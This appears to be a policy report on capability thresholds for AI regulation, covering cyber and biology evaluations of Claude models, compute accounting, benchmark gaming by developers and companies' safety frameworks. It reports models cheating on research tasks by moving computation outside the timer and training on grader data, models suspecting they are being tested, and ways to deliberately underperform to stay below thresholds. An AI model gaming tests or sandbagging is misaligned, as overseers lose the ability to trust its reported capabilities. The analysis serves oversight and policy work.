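Real models also differ from this illustration because developers decide what to train them to do, whereas the formula treats each model's departure from the pattern as luck. A company can give a model extra practice at finding and using software flaws, or leave that practice out.

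### Two models with the same general score

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, compares the model with Claude Mythos 5, which came out in June. On Anthropic's version of the general index, Opus 5 scores 162.1 (95% interval 158.0 to 167.3) and Mythos 5 scores 161.3 (157.3 to 165.4), so the index does not distinguish the two models.

| Test, with safeguards off | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
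|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox flaws: at least partial control | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Firefox flaws: complete exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| Open-source programs: any success | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| Open-source programs: number of complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Simulated multi-stage attacks completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

In the Firefox test, a model receives crashes caused by flaws that Mozilla has since fixed, and must turn one into a working exploit. In the open-source test, it must first find a flaw. Opus 5 gets about as far as Mythos 5 in the early stages of both tests but completes far fewer exploits. A cut-off of 162 on the general index would have covered Opus 5 and exempted Mythos 5, even though Mythos 5 is the better attacker.

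Anthropic says it "did not deliberately train" Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks, so any skill it has probably comes from general improvement. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5* says Anthropic deliberately avoided such training, which is a stronger claim than Anthropic's wording supports. The comparison also can't prove that training explains the gap, because the two models may differ in other ways. Mowshowitz suspects that size matters too, and that it helps more on the hardest and most dangerous tasks than on everyday ones.

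The same results also support using general measures. Without deliberate cyber training, Opus 5 produced 131 complete exploits in 250 Firefox attempts, compared with 22 for Opus 4.8 and 221 for Mythos 5. If Anthropic is right that the gain came from general improvement, that improvement closed more than half the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. A developer that leaves out cyber training can therefore slow the growth of this ability but probably can't prevent it.

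The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found less difference between Opus 5 and Mythos 5. It had an early version of Opus 5 attack three simulated networks. On the first, a company network, Opus 5 completed the whole attack in 8 of 10 attempts, which AISI considered comparable to Mythos 5. On the second, which had some basic defenses, its best attempt got one step further than any earlier model, but it completed fewer steps than Mythos 5 on average. On the third, an industrial control system, neither model finished, and Opus 5 got further on average. AISI judged the two models similarly capable of attacking small, weakly defended company networks once they had access.

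The results may disagree partly because the tests require different things. AISI's networks contain common weaknesses, such as outdated software and reused passwords, which a model has to link into a chain. Mythos 5 has its clearest lead on the Firefox test, which requires a new exploit for a difficult target. The difference in requirements doesn't explain everything, since Mythos 5 also did better on the simulated multi-stage attacks in the table. Time limits also matter. On ExploitGym, Opus 5 comes close to Mythos 5 when both have two hours but falls behind when they have six, so a short test would have missed much of the difference.

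How a model is released also affects whether its general scores predict dangerous capability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 also covers Claude Fable 5, the version for general use. Both run on the same underlying model, and their general scores are broadly comparable. But when Fable 5's safety filters detect a cybersecurity task, they normally pass it to Opus 4.8. The filters triggered throughout Anthropic's cyber tests, so Fable 5 performed almost identically to Opus 4.8 on them. An ordinary user of Fable 5 therefore gets frontier general ability but much weaker help with a cyberattack than the underlying model could give. Someone who bypassed the filters or stole the model would get its full cyber capability.

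### When the biology tests fail to separate the models

Anthropic judged Opus 5 a weaker model than Mythos 5 for developing new biological weapons, although the two scored about the same even on biology tests. On a virology test that includes images, Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56, while human experts averaged 0.22. Opus 5 also matched or slightly beat Mythos 5 on several tests of predicting and designing biological sequences.

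It based this judgment partly on a small experiment in harmless protein design. Each model had 24 hours and $10,000 to plan and run a project to produce 30 proteins that attach to one target but not to a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 produced 17 unranked designs in one of its two attempts and none in the other, where it spent hours checking its own work and then produced no output for the last eight hours.

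Three runs are very little evidence for a decision about weapons risk. Mowshowitz rejects the argument because a sensible user would notice that the model was stuck, step in and try again. This is a good objection, since a rule about misuse should consider what a determined person can get out of a model. Unlike the short tests, the experiment does test whether a model can manage a long project without help. That ability should matter less to a skilled team that supervises the model than to someone who has to leave it to work alone.

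### Biological models outside the general tests

Some biological models have no score on general tests. ESM-2, for example, is a protein language model, which learned patterns in the amino acid sequences of proteins much as a chatbot learns patterns in text. It cannot read a question in English, so it can't take MMLU or a programming test. A rule based on a capability index would therefore never cover it, even if it could help someone design a dangerous protein.

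Definitions of advanced AI can exclude these models too. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI as general-purpose systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. The European Commission's guide to general-purpose models looks at whether a model can generate language, images or video, so a model that produces only protein sequences falls outside it.

The United States once set a separate compute threshold for biological models, which allowed for the smaller compute needs of specialized models. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if they were trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The lower threshold did not distinguish models that had learned about dangerous viruses from those that had learned only about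 crop genes. A model trained on 40% biological data and 60% text would also have fallen under the higher threshold, because its training data was not mainly biological.

General models are also beginning to do the work of specialized models. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model must predict which altered versions of a virus's outer shell will still assemble correctly. The virus is harmless and is used in gene therapy. Opus 5, using only its general knowledge, beat a simple application of the protein model ESM-2. This suggests that general measures may become more informative about capability in biology as general models take over such tasks, at least where they match the specialized tools.

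In another version of the test, the general model trains its own protein model, using one Nvidia H100 chip for up to 24 hours. At half the chip's peak speed, a full day comes to about 4 × 10^19 operations, less than 1/2,000 of the old compute threshold for biological models. The resulting model would be small, and the gene-therapy task is harmless. But such a threshold is easier to stay under when a general model can build a small biological model for each task.

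### From test scores to what people can do

Even a perfect test of a model's knowledge would not measure how much the model helps people. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) measured this in the largest randomized trial of its kind, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Half could use the internet without AI, and the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the usual safety filters off.

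The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They had to work out how to complete five tasks and which materials to use. The main measure was the share who completed three core tasks: keeping cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Together, these tasks stand in for the skills needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence.

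Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.759). Yet the leading models of the time already outscored experts on written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. A regulator who relied on those scores would have expected a much larger effect. The researchers also expected one, and had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without.

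So few people succeeded that, if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. There were also signs of a smaller benefit. In the cell task, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, and 21 of those steps were completed by a larger share of the AI group than of the other group.

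They also pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This interval includes some harm to performance, no effect and more than a doubling of the chance of success. The main result can fairly be described as "no significant gain", but it doesn't show that there was no gain.

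The participants' experiences help explain the gap between test scores and results. People in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video shows what to do with one's hands. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences or recommended the wrong materials, and a novice may not notice. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work, and those who used AI more did no better on the cell task. Experts write benchmark questions in precise technical language, so a model's score reflects help that a novice may not know how to ask for.

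The trial is good evidence that knowledge tests overstated how much the models of mid-2025 could help beginners in a laboratory, but it does not set an upper limit on what later models can do. Most participants had models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4 for most of the eight weeks, and GPT-5 became available only near the end. Models have since improved a great deal, and people have had more practice using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make a real project harder.

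Novices may also be the wrong group to study. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5 on chemical risks, the model gave more help to users with more expertise. For biology, Anthropic ran a planning exercise with six pairs, each with a PhD biologist and an expert in using language models. The pairs had 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, but two of the three pairs without a specialist produced better plans than every pair with one. Graders estimated that such plans would take an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

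Anthropic takes this as a sign that Mythos 5 canceled out the specialists' advantage. The evidence is thin, because there were only six pairs and all of them had the model, so nobody can tell how the specialists would have ranked without it. The exercise also ended with a written plan, while most of the novices in the laboratory trial failed at the physical work. In a separate exercise on catastrophic biological scenarios, five teams reported moderate to high help from Mythos 5 at most stages, but every plan had critical gaps.

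A new laboratory trial with current models would be the most direct way to learn whether models with higher scores now help novices more. It would have to be much larger than the first. If 6.6% of participants succeeded without AI, as in the first trial, researchers would need roughly 900 participants for a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

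## How each kind of trigger can be gamed

High benchmark scores help a company attract customers and investors, but low scores can keep it below a regulatory trigger. It may therefore want to announce a high score while reporting a lower one to the regulator.

Most research on benchmark gaming concerns inflated scores. No publicly documented case seems to exist of a developer lowering a score to escape a legal duty. This absence is weak evidence that developers behave well, because few rules have depended on benchmark scores so far, and a low score attracts less suspicion than a high one. A faulty test setup put DeepSeek-R1 near the bottom of the European ranking by accident, and an outsider who saw only the score could not have ruled out deliberate failure.

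Developers may also prefer not to have evidence of danger. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* notes that lawyers commonly advise companies against putting the dangers of their products in writing, since companies have lost court cases over internal messages about risks. Unless a rule requires documentation, developers have a reason not to record dangerous abilities, and perhaps not to look for them. The paper therefore recommends making developers keep records that outsiders can examine. Courts and the public could then judge how well a company managed its risks, which would give the company a reason to manage them better.

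### Lowering a compute count

Heim and Koessler point out that less training compute normally means a weaker model. A developer who wants to lower the compute count without weakening the model therefore has to do some of the work where it isn't counted.

Distillation can lower a model's counted training compute, since the EU's count for a student model excludes the training of its teacher. But developers also commonly use it for business reasons, because small models are faster and cheaper to run. According to Epoch AI, Meta distilled the two smaller Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth. A regulator therefore can't treat distillation as a sign of evasion.

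The regulator could, however, count the computation that the teacher does for the student. The European Commission's guidelines don't mention the computation a teacher uses to produce outputs for a student to imitate, but their general rule suggests including it. Suppose a teacher with 400 billion parameters processes 12 trillion tokens for a student with 30 billion parameters. Training the student takes 6 × (3 × 10^10) × (1.2 × 10^13) = 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, far below the EU's cut-off. The teacher's part takes 2 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.2 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which brings the total to 1.2 × 10^25, above the cut-off. A student that needed few enough tokens would still fall below it. For such cases, a rule could require a capability test for any student of a covered teacher, a duty light enough to impose on weak students too.

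A developer could also lower its compute count by posting its synthetic data online, because the EU's count excludes the compute used to generate public data. Epoch AI puts this compute at about 25% of the pre-training compute budget for phi-4, which is unusually high. But publishing the data would give it to competitors, so few developers are likely to do it just to lower a count. The Commission could prevent this by counting all the compute a developer uses to generate data for its own model, even if the data is public.

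In the EU, a company can't avoid the compute cut-off by dividing training into stages, because the compute from each stage is added together, but dividing the training between companies might work. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and a second company trains it further with 2.6 × 10^24. The compute behind reused parameters counts, so the finished model is over the cut-off, at 1.06 × 10^25. But the second company used only 32.5% of the original compute, just under the one-third limit in the European Commission's FAQ for modified models. If a regulator applied only the one-third test, neither company would have the duties that come with systemic risk. The regulator should use the combined total instead, at least when the second company knows the first one's figure or the two have planned the work together.

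Companies that rent out chips could help detect this, but each sees only its own share of a training run that moves between data centers, so the regulator would have to combine their records. A bill for chip time also doesn't show whether the chips were training a model, running a failed experiment or answering customers' questions.

That uncertainty leaves room for undercounting. A developer has some freedom to decide which work counts as exempt, such as failed experiments. The 30% error margin also allows a developer whose true total is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to report 9.5 × 10^24. Deliberately choosing a low figure would break the guidelines, which call for the developer's best judgment, but the regulator would have to prove what the developer believed. It would be simpler to require a recalculation from chip logs once training ends, and to use the top of the error range to decide whether the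 model is covered.

Reported compute can be checked against energy use, which rises with the number of chips and the hours they run. Providers must normally record energy consumption in the technical documentation that the EU's AI Office can demand, but providers of free and open-source models can be exempt unless the model poses systemic risk. A developer that understated its compute and released its model as free and open-source might avoid keeping the records that would expose the error.

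A developer can shift effort from training to inference without manipulating how its training compute is counted. It trains a smaller model, then lets the model reason for longer or gives it better tools. Epoch AI's example is Claude Code, which makes Anthropic's models much better at programming by connecting them to other software, with no additional training compute. No method of counting training operations can detect such a gain, so the regulator has to test the model with the tools and token budget that a determined user would have. Longer reasoning makes every answer more expensive, which discourages developers from relying on it for everyday use, but an attacker may need only a few very good answers.

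### Chatbot Arena and inflated scores

Chatbot Arena is a website where people type a prompt, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a ranking that AI companies and the press follow closely. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analyzed data on 2 million of these comparisons and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. They found that the site let a few companies privately test many versions of a model and publish only the best result. Meta privately tested 27 versions in a single month before the release of Llama 4.

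Publishing the best score among several versions of a model inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good, because every score contains some luck. If 27 equally good versions have independent, normally distributed errors, the highest score will on average be about two standard errors too high. The lowest will be too low by the same amount, so a developer that could choose which result to send to a regulator could understate its model's capability by sending the lowest.

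Singh and colleagues also measured how much a developer can gain by training on data from the site. In a controlled experiment, they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test set with the same kind of prompts, more than doubled, from 23.5% to 49.9%, even though this is a milder form of contamination than training on the test questions themselves. Some companies had far more of the site's data than others. Google and OpenAI received an estimated 19.2% and 20.4% of it, while 83 models whose files anyone can download received 29.7% between them.

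Most of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they acknowledge submitting models to it. This is a reason for caution about the charges of favoritism, but it matters less for the training experiment, which other researchers could repeat.

The paper recommends that the site publish every score permanently and limit each company to a small number of private versions, perhaps three at a time. A regulator could adapt this by fixing the number of test runs in advance and requiring developers to report all of them. Singh and colleagues also point out that the version on the leaderboard may differ from the one customers can use. To prevent a developer from testing a weak version and releasing a stronger one, a regulator could compare digital fingerprints of the tested and released model files.

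### Getting below a benchmark cut-off

In their report for the Joint Research Centre, Hobbhahn and colleagues consider two ways a developer could lower a model's benchmark score. The developer could train the model to do worse, either on every test or on the one where a worse result lowers the overall score the most. It could also leave the model unchanged and put little effort into bringing out its abilities.

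The report's three-step procedure makes the first method easier than it needs to be. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro takes no further tests, so the developer of a model that would normally score 80% only has to lower that one result by a little over 15 points. The regulator then never receives the science and mathematics scores that might have shown the MMLU-Pro result to be unusually low for that model. Requiring all three tests for every model would close this gap, and the report says that the tests are cheap and that most developers run MMLU-Pro anyway.

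Weak elicitation takes even less effort and doesn't harm the product. Hobbhahn and colleagues note that the best MMLU-Pro results mostly come from elaborate setups, such as 32 worked examples in the prompt and eight attempts at each question. A developer can get a lower score by asking each question once, without examples. The effect can be large. GPT-6.2 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3, for example, differed by 30 points between two test setups. Intent is very hard to prove because the developer doesn't have to falsify anything.

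### Protocols, hidden questions and repeat tests

Hobbhahn and colleagues would limit this freedom by having the regulator specify how to run each test. On question-and-answer benchmarks, the model would get room to reason but no worked examples. On longer tasks, it would get at least a command line, a way to run Python programs and a tool for editing code. They think developers could still hold back effort on these longer tasks, where results depend more on the software around the model.

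A fixed protocol makes scores comparable, which is enough for judging whether one model is as capable as another. It suits a safeguard trigger less well, because an attacker won't follow the protocol. Kapoor and colleagues argue that finding the most a model can do takes a large budget and sometimes human help. In an Anthropic experiment, models built a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. The experiment cost about $20,000, 20 times the limit that Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest for a benchmark.

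Their report also proposes hidden questions, which a regulator can use to check whether a developer has trained a model to do unusually well or badly on the public ones. Suppose a model gets 60% on 200 public questions and 75% on 200 equally difficult hidden ones. The gap is about 3.2 times its standard error, so it would be hard to explain by chance. A five-point gap would be only about one standard error, and the regulator would need roughly 750 questions in each set for it to reach two standard errors. The comparison would also miss a developer that weakened the model across a whole subject, because the model would then do equally badly on both sets.

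Repeat tests by the regulator can catch underperformance that hidden questions miss. But Hobbhahn and colleagues weaken these tests by counting the regulator's better score only if it comes from "the same methods" that the developer claimed to use. If those methods were poor, repeating them faithfully will produce the same poor score. For a safeguard trigger, the regulator should be free to use any method available to a skilled user.

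The European Commission can evaluate models itself and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine is €300 million. If a false score saved that company €15 million in testing and delay, the maximum fine would outweigh the saving only if the chance of paying it exceeded 5%. If the Commission checked one model in ten, half the checks on false scores would have to lead to the full fine for the chance to reach 5%. The Commission also acknowledges in its guidelines that outside testing of AI models is still developing and that evaluators' methods may be inconsistent at first.

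Hobbhahn and colleagues would forbid developers to train on test questions, whether to raise or lower a score, and they expect statistical analysis or whistleblowers to expose violations. Employees are well placed to know if their company spent far more time improving a model's results for an advertisement than for the regulator's test. Proving this is harder if the company has followed the legal advice to write nothing down, so whistleblower protection works best alongside a duty to keep records.

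### Whether reputation still deters

Hobbhahn and colleagues argue that reputation is the remaining safeguard, because a developer who scores low on well-known benchmarks will appear to have a poor model and may lose customers. This is plausible for a large drop in a widely seen score, but much less convincing near a cut-off. In their example, Mistral Large was below the threshold by only four GPQA answers. A developer might save a great deal of money by having its model get four questions wrong, and hardly any customers would change supplier over that difference.

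The argument also assumes that customers and the regulator see the same number. A company can advertise the result from its best setup and send the regulator a lower one from the official protocol, and both can be accurate. Customers can also try the product themselves, so a low official score may not worry them.

A low score on a test of dangerous abilities can improve a company's reputation. If a company reports that its model gives little help with biological weapons, it appears responsible and avoids having to add stronger safeguards. It therefore has both commercial and regulatory reasons to make little effort to elicit the model's full abilities during testing.

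A rule could make better use of the marketing incentive by counting the highest score a developer has published or shown to customers or investors, if it is above the official one. The developer would then have to stop advertising its high scores to escape the duty. This would work for coding and mathematics, where companies want to boast, but not for dangerous abilities, where they rarely do, so the regulator needs its own testers for those.

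### Fresh items and a chosen examiner

Tests that generate new items, such as C-test ONE, prevent a developer from training on the exact questions, but anyone with a copy of the generator could produce thousands of similar letter series and train a model on them. A developer could also train a model to do badly on letter series in general and lose little business, since few customers pay for that skill. Keeping the questions secret would not reveal this, but comparing the model's letter-series results with its results on other kinds of reasoning might.

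A developer near the cut-off could also lobby for an examiner that tends to give higher scores. In the trial of C-test ONE in *Artificiality's First Exam*, measured abilities were higher with some examiners than with others. The company whose model writes the items might also have an advantage if related models produce and recognize similar patterns, though this is only a possibility.

A regulator could reduce this influence by picking the examiner at random from an approved list after developers have submitted their models. The cut-off could not then be a fixed number of bits, because the scale changes with the examiner. It could instead be the score of an older reference model tested with the same examiner. Universal intelligence has no remedy this easy, because a legislature would have to choose one reference machine from infinitely many.

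### Models that recognize tests

A model could also underperform without its developer's knowledge. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) warns that a model that hides its abilities could stay below regulatory thresholds and so avoid further tests or restrictions. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96% of cases. This does not mean the model hid any abilities. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) argues that Anthropic has published little about how such suspicions change the model's behavior. Without that information, a regulator cannot tell how much to discount a reassuring result.

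### Who can game each measure

| Measure | Who can game it | How cheaply | How it would be noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The developer, alone or with another company | Distillation and optimistic accounting cost little; longer reasoning raises the cost of every answer | Chip logs, energy records and cloud companies' bills; for distillation and longer reasoning, only a test of the finished model |
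| Benchmarks and capability indexes | The developer, or possibly the model itself | Weak elicitation costs almost nothing; training a model to fail costs more and may damage the product | Repeat tests with better methods, hidden questions, higher scores in advertisements, whistleblowers |
| Formal tests | Whoever chooses the reference machine or item generator, and the developer through training | Lobbying for a favorable examiner is cheap; so is weakening a skill that customers don't need | Repeat tests with other examiners, and comparison with results on other kinds of tasks |

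## Capability thresholds in AI companies' safety frameworks

A company with a voluntary safety policy sets its own capability thresholds, runs the tests and decides whether its model has crossed one. The best-known policies are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. All three define thresholds by what people could do with a model or what it could do on its own. None of them specifies a test score that by itself determines whether a model has crossed a threshold.

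### Thresholds written as harm scenarios

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on July 8, 2026, has four thresholds. A model crosses the known-weapons threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It crosses the new-weapons threshold if it can replace rare experts, so that a well-funded team could develop and use a weapon with effects comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The other two cover sabotage by a misaligned model and the automation of research, including research on AI.

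OpenAI's April 2025 framework similarly rates a model "High" for biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. For AI research, its "Critical" level includes producing a generation of progress in one fifth of the time it took in 2024. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework sets "Critical Capability Levels", such as helping people with low or medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. Where these definitions contain numbers, they describe the pace of research rather than test results.

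AI companies use test scores as evidence of whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. OpenAI sets cut-offs for its automated tests, and an internal Safety Advisory Group weighs any result above a cut-off alongside other findings. Google DeepMind sets alert levels below its thresholds for early warning. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer give final approval to its risk assessments.

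*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the policies it graded set no quantitative limit on acceptable risk and named no capability level at which the company would pause development. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance, arguing that they may miss a new risk or be triggered long before the danger is real. That is a reasonable worry, but without fixed tests outsiders have nothing to check the company's verdict against.

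Crossing a threshold also commits Anthropic to less than it once did. Earlier versions of the policy required it to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. Since February 2026 the policy has separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry, which Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow alone. GovAI, a research organization, argues in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that honesty about such limits is better than commitments a company won't follow, though it notes that the new public reports still rely largely on self-reporting. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post from the day of the change, points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise its commitments.

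### How Anthropic decided about new biological weapons

The fullest public record of a decision about a weapons threshold is the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, where Anthropic stated which result on each test it would consider notable. The new-weapons threshold was worded differently then. A model crossed it if it significantly helped groups such as moderately resourced teams with expert support make and use weapons far more damaging than past catastrophes like COVID-19.

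| Test | Notable if | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks, scored automatically | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.94 |
| Virology questions with images | At least 0.221, the experts' average | 0.574 |
| Predicting and designing RNA sequences, compared with 57 people | Above the 75th percentile; at a higher level, above the best person | Above the 75th percentile, below the best person |
| Over a dozen experts rate the model's help from 0 to 4 | Median of 2 for known weapons; a third of the experts give a 4 for new ones | Median of 2, no rating of 4 |
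| Biologists write a procedure for recovering a virus | Fewer than 1.8 critical errors on average, out of 18 | 4.3 |
| Ten biologists plan a catastrophic scenario | One plan that is workable and owes much to the model | None |

Mythos Preview passed most of the automated tests, but nobody produced a sound complete plan with its help. The experts found that it compressed weeks of reading into one session, but that it tended to propose overcomplicated designs, stated guesses as confidently as established steps, and rarely challenged a bad idea. Anthropic concluded that weak open-ended scientific reasoning and poor strategic judgment kept the model below the new-weapons threshold. These weaknesses fit the results in the table, but no cut-off measures them directly. For the known-weapons threshold, Anthropic thought it hard to be confident either way and applied the safeguards.

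Anthropic also conceded that, on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models had already crossed the threshold, since they give "significant help" to anyone whose work they speed up. The company preferred to ask whether a model was as useful as continuous access to a world-leading expert. In May it rewrote the threshold along these lines to "better track the threat model of concern" (Anthropic, 2026). Mowshowitz says in *Claude Opus 4.8* that the new version is strictly harder to cross and therefore weakens the policy.

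Both descriptions seem right. A threshold that nearly every model crosses can't be used to distinguish dangerous models from ordinary ones. But the change had a practical effect within weeks. Anthropic judged in *claude fable 5* that Mythos 5 did not cross the revised threshold, though this was "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It added that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced groups. Under the April wording, that would have come close to saying that Mythos 5 had crossed the threshold.

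Anthropic reached the same verdict on Claude Opus 5.5 in September. It found that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 on the tests and was no better on several of the weaknesses that had counted against Mythos 5.1. Relying on the earlier assessment saves work, but if Anthropic was wrong about Mythos 5.1, it was probably wrong about Opus 5.5 too.

Anthropic treated Opus 5.5 as over the known-weapons threshold and gave it the expanded biological safeguards that it already used for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Anthropic's policy is to extend protections to a wider set of uses when a model crosses the new-weapons threshold, so the company may already be doing much of what it would have to do if it judged that Opus 5.5 had crossed that threshold too. A wrong judgment would therefore do less harm, as long as the safeguards work.

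In November, 32 people used Mythos 5.2 on two planning tasks, one involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other rare earths. Of these, 27 said they could not have finished within the 16 hours allowed without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the plans without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still exaggerated the novelty of minor changes to existing work. Anthropic again judged that the model had not crossed the new-weapons threshold.

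Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the verdict but asks what higher number would have changed it. The estimate of working days is poorly suited to this because it depends so much on the task. Graders had estimated 72.5 days for the crop-protection plans that biologists wrote with the older Mythos 5. A feasibility score could work better. Anthropic could announce in advance that a plan scoring, for example, 7 out of 10 would count as a crossing unless the company published a reason why not. The score would still depend on the graders and the participants' skill, but outsiders would know what to look for. Mowshowitz also doubts that the present method would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

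### What became of the numeric cut-offs

In 2024, Magic, a company that builds AI for programmers, promised in its policy to add a full set of dangerous-capability tests once one of its models scored above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent programming problems. Six months later, DeepSeek-R1 scored about 66%. A rival's score did not trigger Magic's tests, but 50% no longer marked the frontier. An outdated cut-off of this kind is fairly harmless, because the main drawback is that a company catching up with its rivals will run the tests sooner than necessary.

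xAI's 2025 limit on answers to restricted biology and chemistry queries, fewer than 1 in 20, has a different problem. A weak model and a strong one can both meet it, although the few answers that get through are much more dangerous if they come from the strong one. The number stays the same while the risk behind it grows.

Anthropic has used many numerical cut-offs that are not in its policy. To test for automated AI research, it had a suite of tasks with cut-offs based on how long the work would take a skilled person. A model that fell short was probably too weak to speed up research much, so the tests could rule out that it had reached the threshold. By April, Mythos Preview had passed nearly all of the cut-offs. For example, it sped up the training of a language model 52-fold on average, when a fourfold speed-up counted as four to eight hours of human work. It also found two new ways to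 cheat, moving computation outside the timed part of the program in one task and training on the grader's test data in another. Anthropic excluded the flagged runs from the scores.

Failing such a suite is evidence that a model can't automate research, but passing doesn't show that it can, because the tasks are short and have checkable answers. Anthropic therefore no longer bases its verdict on the suite and relies instead on less precise evidence, some of which it calls "inherently subjective".

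### Two slopes for Mythos Preview

One replacement was a general capability index. As defined in April, a model would cross the automated-research threshold if it could substitute for all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if automation dramatically accelerated AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. Anthropic was worried about a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. Such a loop should eventually make the capabilities of new models rise faster.

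To look for one, Anthropic built its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, with about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It plotted every Anthropic model that had set a new high against time, chose one of the models as a breakpoint, and fitted one straight line before it and another after it. The result is

slope ratio = (index points gained per year after the breakpoint) / (index points gained per year before it)

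A ratio of 2 means the index is rising twice as fast as before. Anthropic tried each of the three models before Mythos Preview as the breakpoint. With the break at Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, a ratio of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.3.

The ratios differ so much because the later line has very few models on it. Suppose an index has been rising by 15 points a year, and a new model scores 8 points more than the last one. If the new model is released after two months, the recent pace is 48 points a year and the ratio is 3.2. If it is released after four months, the pace is 24 points a year and the ratio is 1.6, so the release date alone can move the ratio from above 2 to below it. With the two-month gap, a measurement error of 2 points in either direction could also put the ratio anywhere from 2.4 to 4.0.

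Anthropic checked the trend by removing groups of benchmarks and models, and by refitting the index at each past release using only the data available then, to see whether every new model had at first looked like a break from the trend. But it had few benchmarks hard enough for Mythos Preview, so the error bars on that model's score were large. Anthropic was most uncertain about the choice of benchmarks, since another reasonable selection could raise or lower the score. It still accepted that its progress had sped up.

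Anthropic intended the index mainly to rule out acceleration. A straight line would have been good evidence that AI was not speeding up progress, but a bend could also come from more staff, more chips or a good idea. Anthropic gave four reasons for thinking that AI had not doubled the pace of progress.

Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advances, who said that AI models had given them no significant help. This is the most direct evidence, but also the hardest to check because the details are secret. Anthropic did share more details with external reviewers.

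Anthropic also argued that any help from AI in building Mythos Preview came from earlier models, so the bend in the index could not show what Mythos Preview itself would contribute. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that if weaker models had caused a large acceleration, a stronger one should cause a larger one. The objection is correct, but it matters only if AI did cause the bend, which Anthropic denies.

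The third reason was that raising staff productivity does not speed up progress by the same factor. In a survey, technical employees estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive on average. Anthropic estimated that this made overall progress less than twice as fast, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. It estimated that doubling the pace of progress would require about a fortyfold productivity gain, roughly ten times what employees reported.

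Redwood Research reaches a very different figure with a simple model:

speed of progress = (2/3) × L^0.55 + 1/3

L is how many times faster the staff work. The model assumes that research accounts for two thirds of AI progress and larger training runs for the rest. The exponent is below 1 because faster staff still have to wait for experiments. Progress is about 1.75 times as fast when L is 4, and twice as fast when L is about 5.3.

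The value of L at which progress doubles depends heavily on the exponent. Redwood Research considers exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. At 0.3, progress doubles when L is about 21. At 0.7, it doubles when L is about 3.7, so a true fourfold gain would already have passed the threshold. Both values of L are well below Anthropic's fortyfold figure.

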